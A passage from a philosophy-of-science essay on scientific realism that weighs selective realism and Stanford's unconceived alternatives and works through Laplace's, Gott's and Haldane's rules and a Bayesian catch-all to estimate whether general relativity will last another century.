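By then physicists had used Carnot's theory to make an impressive prediction. In 1849 James Thomson calculated from it that pressure lowers the freezing point of water, by 0.0075°C for each atmosphere. His brother William, the future Lord Kelvin, confirmed this within a year. A selective realist can leave caloric out of the calculation by starting from Carnot's principle instead of the assumptions Carnot used to prove it. That is legitimate but rather easy, since anyone can avoid a false assumption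 by starting from a conclusion drawn from it.

### A theory that passes the test and is still wrong

Tulodziecki (2016), in *Against Selective Realism(s)*, applies an earlier version of Vickers's test to the theory of disease that dominated British medicine from the 1840s to the 1870s. Its supporters believed that rotting matter gives off *miasma*, harmful material that spreads through the air and makes people ill. They expected miasma to thin out with height, so cholera should kill fewer people on high ground. The statistician William Farr turned this into a formula. If c is the death rate at a height e above the Thames, and c′ the rate at another height e′, then:

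c = c′ × (e′ + a) / (e + a)

Here a is a constant. If a were 10 feet, for example, the death rate 10 feet above the river would be three times the rate at 50 feet. Farr found that the formula closely matched the recorded deaths in London. A medical officer in Liverpool reported that cholera followed the same law there.

According to Tulodziecki, the prediction depends on the assumptions that rotting matter is the source of cholera and that air carries it. Weakening these assumptions further would lose the prediction, so they pass Vickers's test, and the test would have required belief in miasma. But cholera spreads mainly through water contaminated with sewage.

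A selective realist could reply that Farr needed to assume only that the cause of cholera was more concentrated on low ground, which was true because low-lying districts tended to have dirtier water. But this assumption is little more than a restatement of the pattern Farr found, and it gives no reason to expect his formula. A better reply is that Farr's success was not impressive enough, because his formula has an adjustable constant, whereas Einstein's calculation for Mercury had none. That reply protects the best theories in physics, but it makes belief depend on how impressive a success has to be, which nobody has defined precisely.

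In *Quo Vadis Selective Scientific Realism?*, Vickers (2018) still thinks selective realists are in a strong position. He acknowledges the worry that their view could suffer "death by a thousand qualifications", but considers it unfounded.

### Choosing the winners afterwards

Kyle Stanford (2002) argues in *No Refuge for Realism* that selective realism is unconvincing unless people can apply its criterion before a theory is replaced. He thinks that Kitcher's criterion would classify every part of a theory as idle, and that Psillos's criterion fails on the cases Psillos chose, the ether and caloric.

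In 2006 Stanford added an explanation of why the strategy seems to work so well. Realists use current physics to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its successes, so the two lists would agree even if current physics were wrong.

Psillos replied in 2009 that people can find out what made a theory successful without referring to its successor. His example is Einstein's treatment of Newton's law of gravity. Einstein accepted that the pull of the other planets explained 531 arcseconds per century of the movement of Mercury's perihelion. Newton's theory succeeded here because of its law of attraction, whether or not anyone ever found a better theory. Einstein then required his own theory to reproduce that law as an approximation.

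This answers the charge of circularity in Newton's case, but it doesn't show that a theory's supporters can usually identify the parts that will last while the theory is still secure. Maxwell thought highly of the evidence for the ether and would surely have included it among those parts.

Three years before Einstein abandoned the ether, Poincaré treated Fresnel's equations as permanent and the ether as optional. He also predicted that more exact experiments would only ever reveal the motion of bodies relative to one another. He was right on every point. But he was just as guarded about electrons, and wrote that it would be rash to deny that belief in them might "undergo an eclipse". Electrons are still part of physics. Poincaré correctly identified the equations as lasting, but his caution gave him no way to tell which of two unobservable things, the ether or electrons, would also last.

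Even if an assumption survives a change of theory, it may not be true. Psillos argues that approximate truth best explains why successive theories keep the same assumptions and go on succeeding with them. This is the no-miracles argument applied to a series of theories, and someone who rejects that argument for a single theory has little reason to accept it for several. Theorists also try to preserve what worked, as Einstein did, so some of the agreement between old and new theories is deliberate.

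### What physicists can tell apart

The optimistic induction that Gyenis defends concerns only theories' ability to distinguish observably different situations, so it avoids the question of which assumptions were true. He defines this ability in terms of the possible descriptions a theory provides, such as the solutions of its equations. Only some of them will fit what people observe in a given region of space over a given period, to the accuracy the theory allows. If exactly the same descriptions fit two such regions, the theory doesn't distinguish them. The theory's *empirical structure* is the way it groups regions that it doesn't distinguish.

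Two boxes of gas with the same pressure, temperature and volume have the same description in classical thermodynamics. They have different descriptions in statistical mechanics, which describes the gas as moving molecules, because the molecules in the two boxes move differently. A later theory preserves the empirical structure of an earlier one if any two regions with different descriptions in the earlier theory also have different descriptions in the later one.

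Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity, which replaced it, can both describe ten years of planetary motion. Over a million years, only general relativity can, because the Newtonian error of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit would add up to about 119 degrees.

The induction depends on the claim that later physics has preserved the empirical structure of earlier physics. Gyenis doesn't fully defend this claim, but he answers some likely counterexamples. One kind is a *Kuhn loss*, named after the historian Thomas Kuhn, in which a new theory can't match some success of the old one. Gyenis replies that in the cases he knows of, physicists either lost an explanation without losing a prediction or never discarded the relevant equation.

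Another possible counterexample is the N-ray, a form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot believed he could detect in the early twentieth century. A visiting physicist showed that Blondlot couldn't detect it under ordinary precautions against bias. Gyenis doesn't count the N-ray as a loss, since Blondlot had never been able to tell when the rays were present.

These answers are fair, but they make the historical claim safer by narrowing it. His definition of physics at a given time also narrows it. The definition includes every theory that physicists then accept, so an old theory still in use can preserve a distinction that newer theories can't reproduce. The remaining claim is roughly that physicists don't discard genuine predictive success, which the history of physics supports well. But to apply it to a particular result, a person must first judge whether the success is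 genuine, and that judgment can be mistaken, as Blondlot's was about N-rays.

### Naming the survivors today

We can try Vickers's test on general relativity. The theory's predictions for Mercury and for satellite clocks require its equations, at least as very good approximations, but they don't require spacetime to be curved. An equivalent theory, a form of teleparallel gravity, makes the same predictions without curvature. In that theory, gravity is due to a different geometric property, called torsion. So the successes of general relativity don't directly support the claim that gravity is curvature, and physicists might drop that claim in a successor theory, as they dropped Bohr's orbits.

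We can reasonably be more confident about electrons. Physicists have described the electron as a tiny charged body, a particle in orbit and a disturbance in a quantum field, with the same charge and mass throughout. A later theory will very probably include something with that charge and mass, even if it gives a new account of what that thing is. This judgment concerns one well-studied case, and no criterion philosophers have proposed would reliably support a similar judgment for every entity in the Standard Model.

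We can therefore predict some of what will survive, with much more confidence about tested predictions than about any account of what underlies them. The equations should also last as approximations, but only under the conditions and to the precision at which they have been tested.

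## Can the record be turned into a probability?

The obvious way to put a number on confidence in a theory is to count past successes and failures. General relativity is a good test case because it is 111 years old and the overturning of its predecessor, Newtonian gravity, is unusually well documented. What is the chance that general relativity will last another 100 years?

Unless stated otherwise, "overthrow" here means what happened to Newton's law of gravity in 1915. The law turned out to fail outside the range where it had been tested, and its ontology was replaced.

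### Laplace's rule of succession

If something has happened s times in n trials, Laplace's rule gives the chance that it will happen next time as:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that the chance of success is the same in every trial, and that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. We can model this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 as a threshold, then another for each trial, and counting the trial as a success if its number is below the threshold. After n trials, the n + 1 numbers drawn divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 2 gaps, and the next number is equally likely to land in any of them. If s trials succeeded, s + 1 of the gaps are below the threshold, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

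The same picture shows how to predict many trials at once. A theory survives n years in a row if the bar is the highest of n + 1 numbers, which has a chance of 1/(n + 1). It survives n + m years in a row if the bar is the highest of n + m + 1 numbers. Dividing the second chance by the first gives the probability that a theory with n years behind it will survive m more:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Carnap's method gives the same figures. For general relativity, n is 111 and m is 100, so the probability is 112/212, or about 0.53.

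Laplace's example was the sunrise. He took history to be 5,000 years old, or 1,826,213 sunrises without a failure, and put the odds on another at 1,826,214 to 1. The rule gives much lower probabilities over long periods. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, calculates from the same data that the chance of the sun rising every day for the next 4,000 years is 0.56.

Critics have often ridiculed Laplace for the sunrise calculation, but Zabell points out that they tend to leave out what he wrote next, that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan likewise described the rule's results as "merely minima", which other knowledge may increase. For general relativity, though, other knowledge can also lower the figure. Physicists know that the theory conflicts with quantum mechanics, and the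 rule does not account for this conflict.

The answer also depends on the unit of time. After one century of success, the probability of another is 2/3 if we count in centuries but 0.526 if we count in days. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* describes a version that avoids this problem.

The starting point matters more. The rule gives a new theory a 50% chance of being overturned in its first year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this usually exaggerates the chance of unprecedented events, and recommends choosing a lower figure based on similar cases or common sense. Setting the first-year risk at 1 in 200 is equivalent to adding 198 years of success to general relativity's record, and it raises the answer to 310/410, or about 0.76.

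Like Carnap's method, Laplace's rule gives no chance to the possibility that a theory will last for ever. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane changed this by giving half of the starting probability to a law without exceptions and spreading the other half evenly, as Laplace had. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, work out the resulting chance of m more successes after n:

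(n + 1)/(n + 2) + [1/(n + 2)] × [(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)]

The first part is the chance that the theory is permanent, and the second is the chance that it isn't permanent but survives the next m years. For general relativity, the total is 0.996 if permanence starts with a probability of 50%, 0.96 if it starts with 10%, and 0.78 if it starts with 1%. So the same 111 years can support anything from 0.53 to 0.996, depending on how probable someone thought permanence was before 1915.

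### Gott's argument from age

In 1969 the American astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no reason to think he had come at a special moment in its history, so he gave a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of its existence. If he was at the start of that middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and if he was at the end, it would be a third as long. He told a friend that there was a 50% chance that the Wall would last between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, according to *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critical paper by the physicist Carlton Caves. The Wall came down 20 years later.

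Gott published the general argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a thing's life, the chance that its future will be at least Y times as long as its past is:

1 / (1 + Y)

For general relativity to last another century, Y is 100/111 and the chance is again about 0.53. Gott prefers to give a 95% range, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. For general relativity, this is about 3 to 4,300 more years.

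As the unit of time in Laplace's rule gets shorter, the extra 1s in the formula become negligible and it reduces to n/(n + m), which is Gott's formula written differently. The agreement between the two is therefore not independent confirmation of either.

In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) reports several tests of the 95% range. The largest covers the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. The range had proved right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided.

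In his follow-up paper, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves does not dispute that the rule works for a group like this. In any crowd, about half the people are in the first half of their lives. But it doesn't follow that a 60-year-old in the crowd has a 50% chance of reaching 120. Once we know someone's age, the forecast should depend on how long people usually live.

Caves offered Gott a bet on this. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves would bet $1,000 per dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died. Gott replies that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that the rule applies to a dog picked at random or to the whole group. This reply doesn't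 help with general relativity, which is a single theory whose age we know.

Caves does allow the rule when nobody can identify a typical lifespan. Using it then amounts to assuming that half the things that reach any given age go on to reach twice that age. This assumption is plainly false for dogs and less obviously false for fundamental theories, which have no known natural lifespan, but there are too few theories to check it.

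### Adding Newton to the count

Both calculations use only the history of general relativity. Newton's law stood for 228 years before it fell, so the two theories together have had one overthrow in 339 theory-years. If the risk is 1/339 every year, the chance of surviving the next 100 is:

(1 − 1/339)^100 ≈ 0.74

Laplace's rule gives 0.60 for the same record, because its starting assumption still counts against the theory. The larger problem is that a single event is very little evidence for estimating a rate. A standard 95% interval runs from one overthrow every 61 years to one every 13,400, which puts the chance that general relativity survives the century between 19% and 99%.

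The count changes if we include only failures inside the tested range. Newton's law still works where astronomers of his day had checked it, so its run of success did not end in 1915 and has now lasted 339 years. The plain frequency of failure is then zero, which would make another century of success certain. Laplace's rule gives that outcome a probability of 340/440, or 0.77, and Haldane's gives it 0.999.

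Certainty is too strong, since a finite run of successes cannot rule out a failure. But a probability of 0.77 is far too low. It would mean a nearly one in four chance that, within a century, gravity will stop behaving as it always has in some familiar setting, such as the orbits of satellites. Hardly any physicist would accept that, and they would be right, because they know much more about satellites than how many years the calculations have worked.

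### Two hundred years

The lowest probability comes from William Newton-Smith's suggestion that scientists will find any theory false within about 200 years. Read strictly, this means they will find general relativity, which dates from 1915, false by 2115, so its chance of lasting until 2126 is zero.

Newton's law, the most famous fallen theory, outlasted this 200-year limit by 28 years. Other theories have outlasted it by more. A contributor to the website AskPhilosophers cites the circulation of the blood, which William Harvey described in 1628 and doctors still accept. Newton-Smith wrote "say 200 years", so he probably didn't mean the number to be exact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that current theories are strictly false but argued that they are closer to the truth than older ones because they predict more.

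His version at least has a deadline. In *The Unvirtuous Prediction of the Pessimistic Induction*, Park (2021) complains that most pessimists never say when present theories will fall. He compares them to a fortune-teller who predicts a misfortune without a date and can always answer that it is still on its way. The only other deadline Park discusses is the fifty years in Hilary Putnam's version of the argument, which would run out in about 2028. Park notes that most of the theoretical terms of Putnam's time still seem to name something real. But Putnam was describing a conclusion he hoped to avoid, so it hardly counts as a failed forecast.

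Park is right that a prediction with no time limit is almost impossible to test. However, he asks for more than pessimists need to provide. Physicists can't predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but they can measure how long half of a large sample takes to decay. A pessimist who gave a similar rate for theories would make a testable claim, though testing it would take far more theories than the history of gravity provides.

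The results so far are:

| Method | Chance that general relativity lasts another 100 years |
|---|---|
| Newton-Smith's 200 years, read strictly | 0 |
| Laplace's rule, 111 years without overthrow | 0.53 |
| Gott's argument | 0.53 |
| One overthrow in 339 theory-years | 0.74 |
| Laplace's rule with a first-year risk of 1 in 200 | 0.76 |
| Haldane's rule | 0.996 |
| **Counting only failures inside the tested range** | |
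| Laplace's rule, 339 years without failure | 0.77 |
| Haldane's rule, 339 years without failure | 0.999 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The answers differ because the methods rest on different assumptions about what general relativity is like and which past cases resemble it.

### Which past cases count?

A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which we take a frequency. The *reference class problem* is that any single case belongs to many such classes, and these usually give different frequencies.

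On the day Gott's paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days. Gott's rule, which uses only that number, gave a 95% chance that Clinton would stay in office for between 3 and 4,953 more days. The terms of earlier presidents gave a range of 72 to 4,295 days. Adding the rules of the constitution and past rates of re-election, death and removal narrowed it to 226 to 2,796. Clinton left 2,795 days later, so all three ranges were right, though they were very different forecasts. Gott accepts that a forecast based on more data can be better, and recommends his own rule for cases where no other data are available.

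Presidents form an obvious class of more than 40 people who held the same job, but general relativity could count as a theory of gravity, a fundamental theory, a theory more than a century old or simply a successful scientific theory. Laudan's six-to-one guess implies that about 86% of successful theories are false, whereas scientists had abandoned only 15% of the theories in Mizrahi's sample. Even among theories of gravity, the estimate depends on the starting date. Starting in 1644 with Descartes's whirlpools instead of in 1687 with Newton gives two overthrows in 382 years and lowers general relativity's chance of surviving another century from 0.74 to 0.59.

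Almost no theories are as precise, as general and as well tested as general relativity, so a class limited to such theories is too small to give a stable frequency. A broader class has enough members, but most of them are too unlike general relativity for the frequency to mean much.

### What counts as one theory?

The probability depends on what counts as a new theory. If general relativity is a single theory dating from 1915, Laplace's rule gives it a 53% chance of surviving another century. But Einstein added a cosmological constant to its equations in 1917 and dropped it in 1931, and most cosmologists have included one since the 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. If each change made a new theory, the current version is only 28 years old, and its chance of surviving another century falls to 22%.

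Most physicists would say a cosmological constant is an adjustment within the theory. That seems right, but nobody has a general rule for separating adjustments from replacements. Pessimists can therefore raise the number of overthrows, and optimists can lower it, by choosing how many corrections to count as new theories rather than refinements.

### Past theories are not separate draws

Norton notes that Laplace also assumed each sunrise is independent of the next, like repeated tosses of the same coin. The years in a theory's life don't carry equal, independent risks. Newton's law was in danger only once measurements were precise enough to expose the problem with Mercury. A theory's age is therefore a poor measure of how much risk it has survived.

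Theories are also not independent of each other. Several parts of nineteenth-century physics were overturned within about thirty years, because relativity and quantum mechanics each affected more than one of them. Someone who counts these as separate failures is partly counting the same event several times.

Samuel Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, points out another connection, which favours the optimist. Rival theories about the same thing can't all be true, so ruling out one makes the others more likely. If Hercule Poirot finds that his first five suspects have alibis, he suspects the remaining people more, rather than inferring that nobody committed the murder. Ruhmkorff calls this effect *attrition* and says that a simple count of past failures ignores it.

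Eliminating false theories can raise the probability that the true one is not among the remaining candidates. Ruhmkorff imagines an urn that held 100 balls, one red for the true theory and 99 white for false ones. There is a 10% chance that the red ball has already fallen out through a hole. If someone draws balls without putting them back and all of them are white, the chance that the red one is missing rises to 18% after 50 draws, 53% after 90 and 92% after 99.

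The chance that the next ball will be red also rises throughout, from 0.9% at the start to about 8% when only one ball is left. So a long series of failures can make the next theory more likely to be true than the last one was, while also making it more likely that the true theory isn't available. The balance depends on the number of balls and the initial chance of a leak. Scientists know neither number for theories, and they don't start with a complete list of candidates.

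### What a frequency leaves out

The first detection of gravitational waves, in 2015, confirmed a prediction of general relativity. Laplace's rule would have given general relativity a 50.0% chance of lasting another 100 years in 2014 and a 50.5% chance in 2016. The increase comes entirely from the passing of two years, so it would have been the same if nobody had built the detectors.

The rule also takes no account of evidence against a theory. In 1914 it would have given Newton's law a 70% chance of lasting another century, higher than in any earlier year, although astronomers had known about Mercury's unexplained motion for 55 years. In 1916 it would have given general relativity a 2% chance of lasting 100 years, which the theory has since done.

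The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection to the pessimistic induction. If past failures alone determine the probability that a current theory is true, evidence for the theory cannot change that probability, which "makes a mockery" of looking for evidence.

A pessimist can reply that a frequency is only a base rate, which we should then adjust in the light of the evidence. This is reasonable, but to know how far to adjust it for general relativity, we would need to know how often theories that were later overturned had passed tests as demanding as those general relativity has passed. We could learn this only from the history of science, and very few overturned theories have faced comparable tests.

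### Smaller inductions

Ruhmkorff thinks that pessimists should replace global inductions, which cover the whole of science, with local ones, which cover a single field or method. His example is the review of highly cited medical studies that Fahrbach also uses. By his count, 41% of the results that had been tested again failed.

This induction avoids most of the problems with counting theories. Published results are easy to tell apart, and citation counts roughly measure how widely researchers accepted them. The studies come from a 14-year period in which medical research methods changed little. Some causes of error are also known, such as small samples, the lack of random assignment and journals' preference for striking results.

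The conclusion is just as narrow. It gives a reason to distrust the first striking study of a new treatment, but not to doubt that germs cause disease. Ruhmkorff also does not think that pessimists could add up enough local inductions to discredit science as a whole, because each induction uses some scientific methods to check others, and the methods used for checking have to be trustworthy.

He also suggests a way to include theories that are still standing. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are alive at the end of a trial. They record that each of these patients has survived *at least* so many years, and use survival analysis to combine these incomplete lifetimes with the complete ones. The figure of one overthrow in 339 theory-years treats general relativity the same way. Ruhmkorff proposes asking historians which theories in a field scientists accepted, when,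 by what methods, and when they gave them up.

A survey of historians would be well worth doing for many fields. It would not help much with fundamental physics, where the historical record contains too few theories to estimate a probability. There have been only two theories of gravity, for example.

### What the counts can support

The record does not support a point estimate of the chance that general relativity will survive the next century. A specific figure, such as 53% or 74%, mostly reflects an assumption.

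The record supports a range of probabilities, though a very wide one. If the yearly risk has been roughly constant, the record counts strongly against rapid turnover. If a theory of gravity had only a 5% chance of lasting any given century, we would expect about ten overthrows in 339 years, and there has been one. But the same record fits a 30% chance of surviving the century almost as well as a 90% chance. The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful.

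The counts are also a bad way to rank theories. Laplace's rule gives the Standard Model about a 34% chance of lasting another century and general relativity 53%, but they differ only because the Standard Model is some 60 years younger. The rule doesn't account for how hard the tests each theory has passed were.

Ranking the kinds of failure is safer. A theory that failed inside its tested range would count as overthrown under any definition, but a theory can be overthrown without failing there, as Newton's was. So whichever method we use, we can't rate the tested predictions of general relativity as more likely to fail than the theory as a whole, and the history of gravity suggests that they are much less likely to.

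## Can theories nobody has thought of be given a probability?

Counting overturned theories is little help with gravity, because there have been only two theories to count. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, proposed studying scientists instead. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, he looked at scientists who had settled on a theory and found that they had never thought of the kind of theory that later replaced it. If today's scientists are no better at thinking of alternatives, their theories probably have *unconceived alternatives* too, which fit the present evidence just as well but nobody has formulated.

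An unconceived alternative fits the evidence already collected, so it gives no reason to expect the accepted theory to fail within the tested range. It could differ from that theory in its predictions for untested conditions, or in its account of what exists, which is Stanford's main concern.

### Choosing a theory by elimination

Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which is called *eliminative inference*. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, uses a murder case to show that this reasoning can be sound. If one of five people in an isolated manor committed a murder and four have alibis, the fifth is guilty. Elimination works only if the suspects include the murderer.

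The French physicist Pierre Duhem doubted that physicists could ever be sure they had listed every possible hypothesis. He asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou (2022), *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*). His example was light. If light consisted of particles of the kind Newton described, it should travel faster in water than in air, and if it consisted of waves, it should travel more slowly. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly, which ruled out Newton's particles, and most physicists concluded that light was a wave in the ether. Quantum theory later gave a third account that nobody had thought of in 1850, in which light spreads like a wave but delivers its energy in packets.

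Stanford took his main cases from nineteenth-century biology, where he expected unconceived alternatives to be harder to find than in theoretical physics. Ruhmkorff (2011) summarises them in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of the body gives off particles that pass to the offspring, so a mother's nose helps to produce her daughter's nose. He didn't consider that both noses might be caused by hereditary material that the mother had received and passed on. Francis Galton didn't consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on the others. August Weismann didn't conceive of how cells as different as skin and nerve cells could carry identical, complete copies of the hereditary information.

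Stanford expects this to continue. He thinks scientists will come up with some of today's missing alternatives and test them, but by then there will be new ones nobody has thought of. He concludes that people should rely on fundamental theories for predictions without believing their descriptions of remote parts of nature.

Stanford thinks his argument is harder to answer than the pessimistic induction because it generalises about scientists rather than theories. A defender of general relativity can point out that it has passed stricter tests than Newton's law of gravity had, but the claim that today's physicists are more imaginative than Newton or Maxwell is much less plausible. Magnus adds that scientists are easier to count than theories.

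Stanford's argument leaves out some of the best evidence against current theories. Frost-Arnold, in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, points out that Stanford can't use cases in which scientists already knew of the theory that later won. For example, Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists knew of the idea but rejected it for about fifty years.

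### A new problem, or the old one again?

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, calls Stanford's argument "a novel red herring". He accepts that scientists don't think of all the promising alternatives, but says this should surprise no one who has been paying attention. In his view, realists need to show that some parts of current theories will last, which they already had to do to answer the pessimistic induction. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) reports that Juha Saatsi also doubts that the argument is as new as Stanford says.

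Magnus replies that some good answers to the pessimistic induction don't work against Stanford's argument. For example, some realists compare science to natural selection. They argue that bad theories die out, so past failures are a reason to expect the survivors to be fit. But selection can act only on theories that somebody has proposed, however severe the tests are.

Chakravartty answers that realists should believe in well-confirmed properties, such as negative charge, which experimenters can manipulate in very systematic ways. This is a sensible guide to what a future theory will keep, but it doesn't make such a theory any less likely, so it doesn't help predict whether general relativity will be replaced.

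Magnus also thinks that Stanford's argument applies to fewer claims than Stanford suggests. Astronomers have measured the bending of starlight by the Sun during eclipses, rather than inferring it by eliminating rivals. The argument has more force where physicists accept a cause mainly because the other known candidates have failed. By this standard, it threatens the claim that a cosmological constant causes the universe's expansion to accelerate, but has little force against the acceleration itself.

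Magnus doubts that the theories scientists did miss were always as well supported as the ones they accepted. In 1785 every known observation was compatible with special relativity, because nobody had measured anything moving fast enough to show its effects. But if someone had proposed the theory then, physicists would have had no reason to take it seriously. He compares this to the idea that we live in a computer simulation. We would have to accept that idea if we woke up outside the simulation, but this doesn't mean we should take it seriously now.

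This is a good defence of the physicists of 1785, who were reasonable to prefer Newton's mechanics. But it is not much use for forecasting whether a theory will last, because Newton's was still replaced 120 years later.

### Do communities search better than individuals?

Other scientists soon thought of the alternatives that Darwin, Galton and Weismann had missed. The philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore objected in 2008 that Stanford had shown only that individuals overlook alternatives. A large community whose members communicate well might find nearly all the alternatives in time, even if no member is more imaginative than Darwin.

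*Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (Stanford 2015) answers that modern scientific communities are worse at finding radical alternatives than earlier ones. Many early scientists were wealthy amateurs who could pursue any idea they liked. From the middle of the nineteenth century, scientists' livelihoods increasingly depended on their colleagues' good opinion. After the Second World War, scientists also came to depend on grants approved by other experts in their field, and the growth of large, expensive projects left even less room for unusual ideas. The physicist Luis Alvarez said that no panel of his peers would have approved the 72-inch bubble chamber, a particle detector he built.

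Stanford also cites experiments on reviewers. In a 1977 experiment, referees rated a manuscript's methods and data more highly when its conclusions agreed with their presumed views. In a 2000 experiment, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional medical treatments above invented studies of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong. More communication may not help, since Kevin Zollman's models of scientific communities suggest that members who share more information agree sooner but are more likely to settle on the wrong view.

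This evidence shows that reviewers are biased against unorthodox work, but it doesn't show that modern communities think of fewer alternatives than earlier ones did. There are far more scientists now, so even a small share of them could produce a greater number of radical ideas than all the gentleman scientists of 1800. Theoretical physics is also a poor example of conservatism, since writing down a new theory of gravity needs little funding and physicists have published a great many. Stanford's argument applies better to expensive experiments, which physicists may need to find out that a new theory is required.

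Michael Devitt (2009), in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?*, calls Stanford's version of the pessimistic induction the most powerful challenge to realism but thinks realists can meet it. He argues that current theories are more successful than the ones they replaced because scientists developed and tested them with better methods. K. Brad Wray replies in *Method and Continuity in Science* that there may be unconceived methods as well as unconceived theories. Past scientists couldn't foresee the methods that would expose their mistakes, and today's scientists may be in the same position. Better methods are a reason for more confidence in a theory that has passed their tests, but methods for testing theories don't supply the theories to test.

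### Failing to see tigers

Ruhmkorff points out that even if Stanford is right that scientists are bad at noticing alternative theories, it doesn't follow that there are any to notice.

Stanford's historical cases can't settle this, because they all involve theories that scientists later gave up. When scientists replace a theory, the successor is usually one that nobody had thought of when the old theory was first accepted. So anyone who looks only at replaced theories will find unconceived alternatives almost every time, whether or not today's theories have any. Theories that are still accepted might provide counterevidence, but nobody can show that they have no unconceived alternatives. Stanford's main cases are also successive theories of heredity, at most one of which could be right.

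The effect of past failures depends on how many candidate theories there are, as with Ruhmkorff's urn. Some philosophers find it obvious that there are many plausible theories. Bas van Fraassen wrote that "there are many theories, perhaps never yet formulated", that explain the evidence at least as well as the best current ones. Others, such as Richard Boyd, think that a plausible theory has to fit so much established knowledge that few candidates remain.

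This is a strong objection to Stanford's conclusion that there probably are unconceived alternatives, but it doesn't show that there probably aren't any. Ruhmkorff admits that someone who fully believes a theory because its rivals have failed still needs a reason to think the list of rivals was complete, and that realists have not provided one.

In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff suggests that scientists could eventually have evidence that they had found the serious theories. They would have it if they kept looking hard for rivals for centuries, with funding for unpopular views, and the main theories stayed the same. But today's physicists won't live to see this, just as the masons who began a cathedral didn't live to see it finished. He tentatively concludes that people may reasonably be either optimistic or pessimistic in the meantime. For physics, this would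 mean that two people with the same evidence can give quite different probabilities to an unimagined theory without either making a mistake.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayes' rule can include theories that nobody has thought of by treating them as a single item on the list. The *catch-all hypothesis* states that none of the listed theories is true. With an accepted theory T, one known rival R and the catch-all C, the rule becomes:

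P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / [P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | R) × P(R) + P(E | C) × P(C)]

Suppose that before an experiment a physicist gives T a probability of 0.6, R a probability of 0.3 and C the remaining 0.1. T says that the result is certain, and R gives it a chance of only 0.001. The result occurs. The new probability of T is then:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.0003 + 0.1x)

Here x is the probability of the result if none of the listed theories is true. The answer depends on x as follows.

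| Chance of the result under the catch-all (x) | Probability of T afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% |
| 0.5 | 92.3% |
| 1 | 85.7% |

The experiment has practically eliminated the known rival in every row, but the remaining doubt about T ranges from less than 0.1% to more than 14%, depending on x. Neither the experiment nor the two theories determine x. The catch-all covers every theory that nobody has formulated, and x is the average probability of the result under those theories, weighted by their plausibility. To calculate that average, the physicist would have to know what the theories are.

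Further experiments can raise the probability of T only up to a limit. Each success rules out the unimagined theories that predicted something else, but none can rule out those that agree with T about everything physicists can test. Suppose that T starts with a probability of 0.6, the catch-all starts with 0.1, and 1% of the catch-all's initial probability belongs to theories of this kind. The probability of T can then never rise above 0.6/(0.6 + 0.001), or 99.8%, however many tests it passes. If the share is 50%, the limit is 92.3%. The limit depends on this share, which is also unknown.

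The same calculation is much more reassuring about predictions. If x is 1, the catch-all ends up with about 14%, all of it held by theories that predicted the result correctly. Most of a 14% doubt about general relativity would therefore concern untested conditions or the theory's account of what exists, rather than whether the next satellite clock will behave as predicted. This assumes that theories like the 2040 law, which match the accepted one until some date and then depart from it, should get little of the 14%.

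Ruhmkorff uses the catch-all to show what would follow if Stanford were right. The catch-all would then contain at least one theory as plausible as T, so its probability should be at least as high as T's. Suppose that T and the catch-all each start at 0.4 and the known rival at 0.2. If a result eliminates the rival, and the catch-all accounts for that result as well as T does, T rises only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4), or 50%. Whatever the starting numbers, T can't get past 50% this way. But this limit depends on the assumption that an equally good alternative exists, and Ruhmkorff thinks Stanford has not established that.

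### Reserving probability for new theories

Philosophers have proposed several ways to handle the catch-all when its probability is unknown. Abner Shimony, an American philosopher and physicist, recommended in 1970 that scientists include it but not assign it a probability. In the example, they could no longer say how probable T is, but they could still compare T with its rival, R. T was twice as probable as R before the experiment and is 2,000 times as probable afterwards, whatever the value of x.

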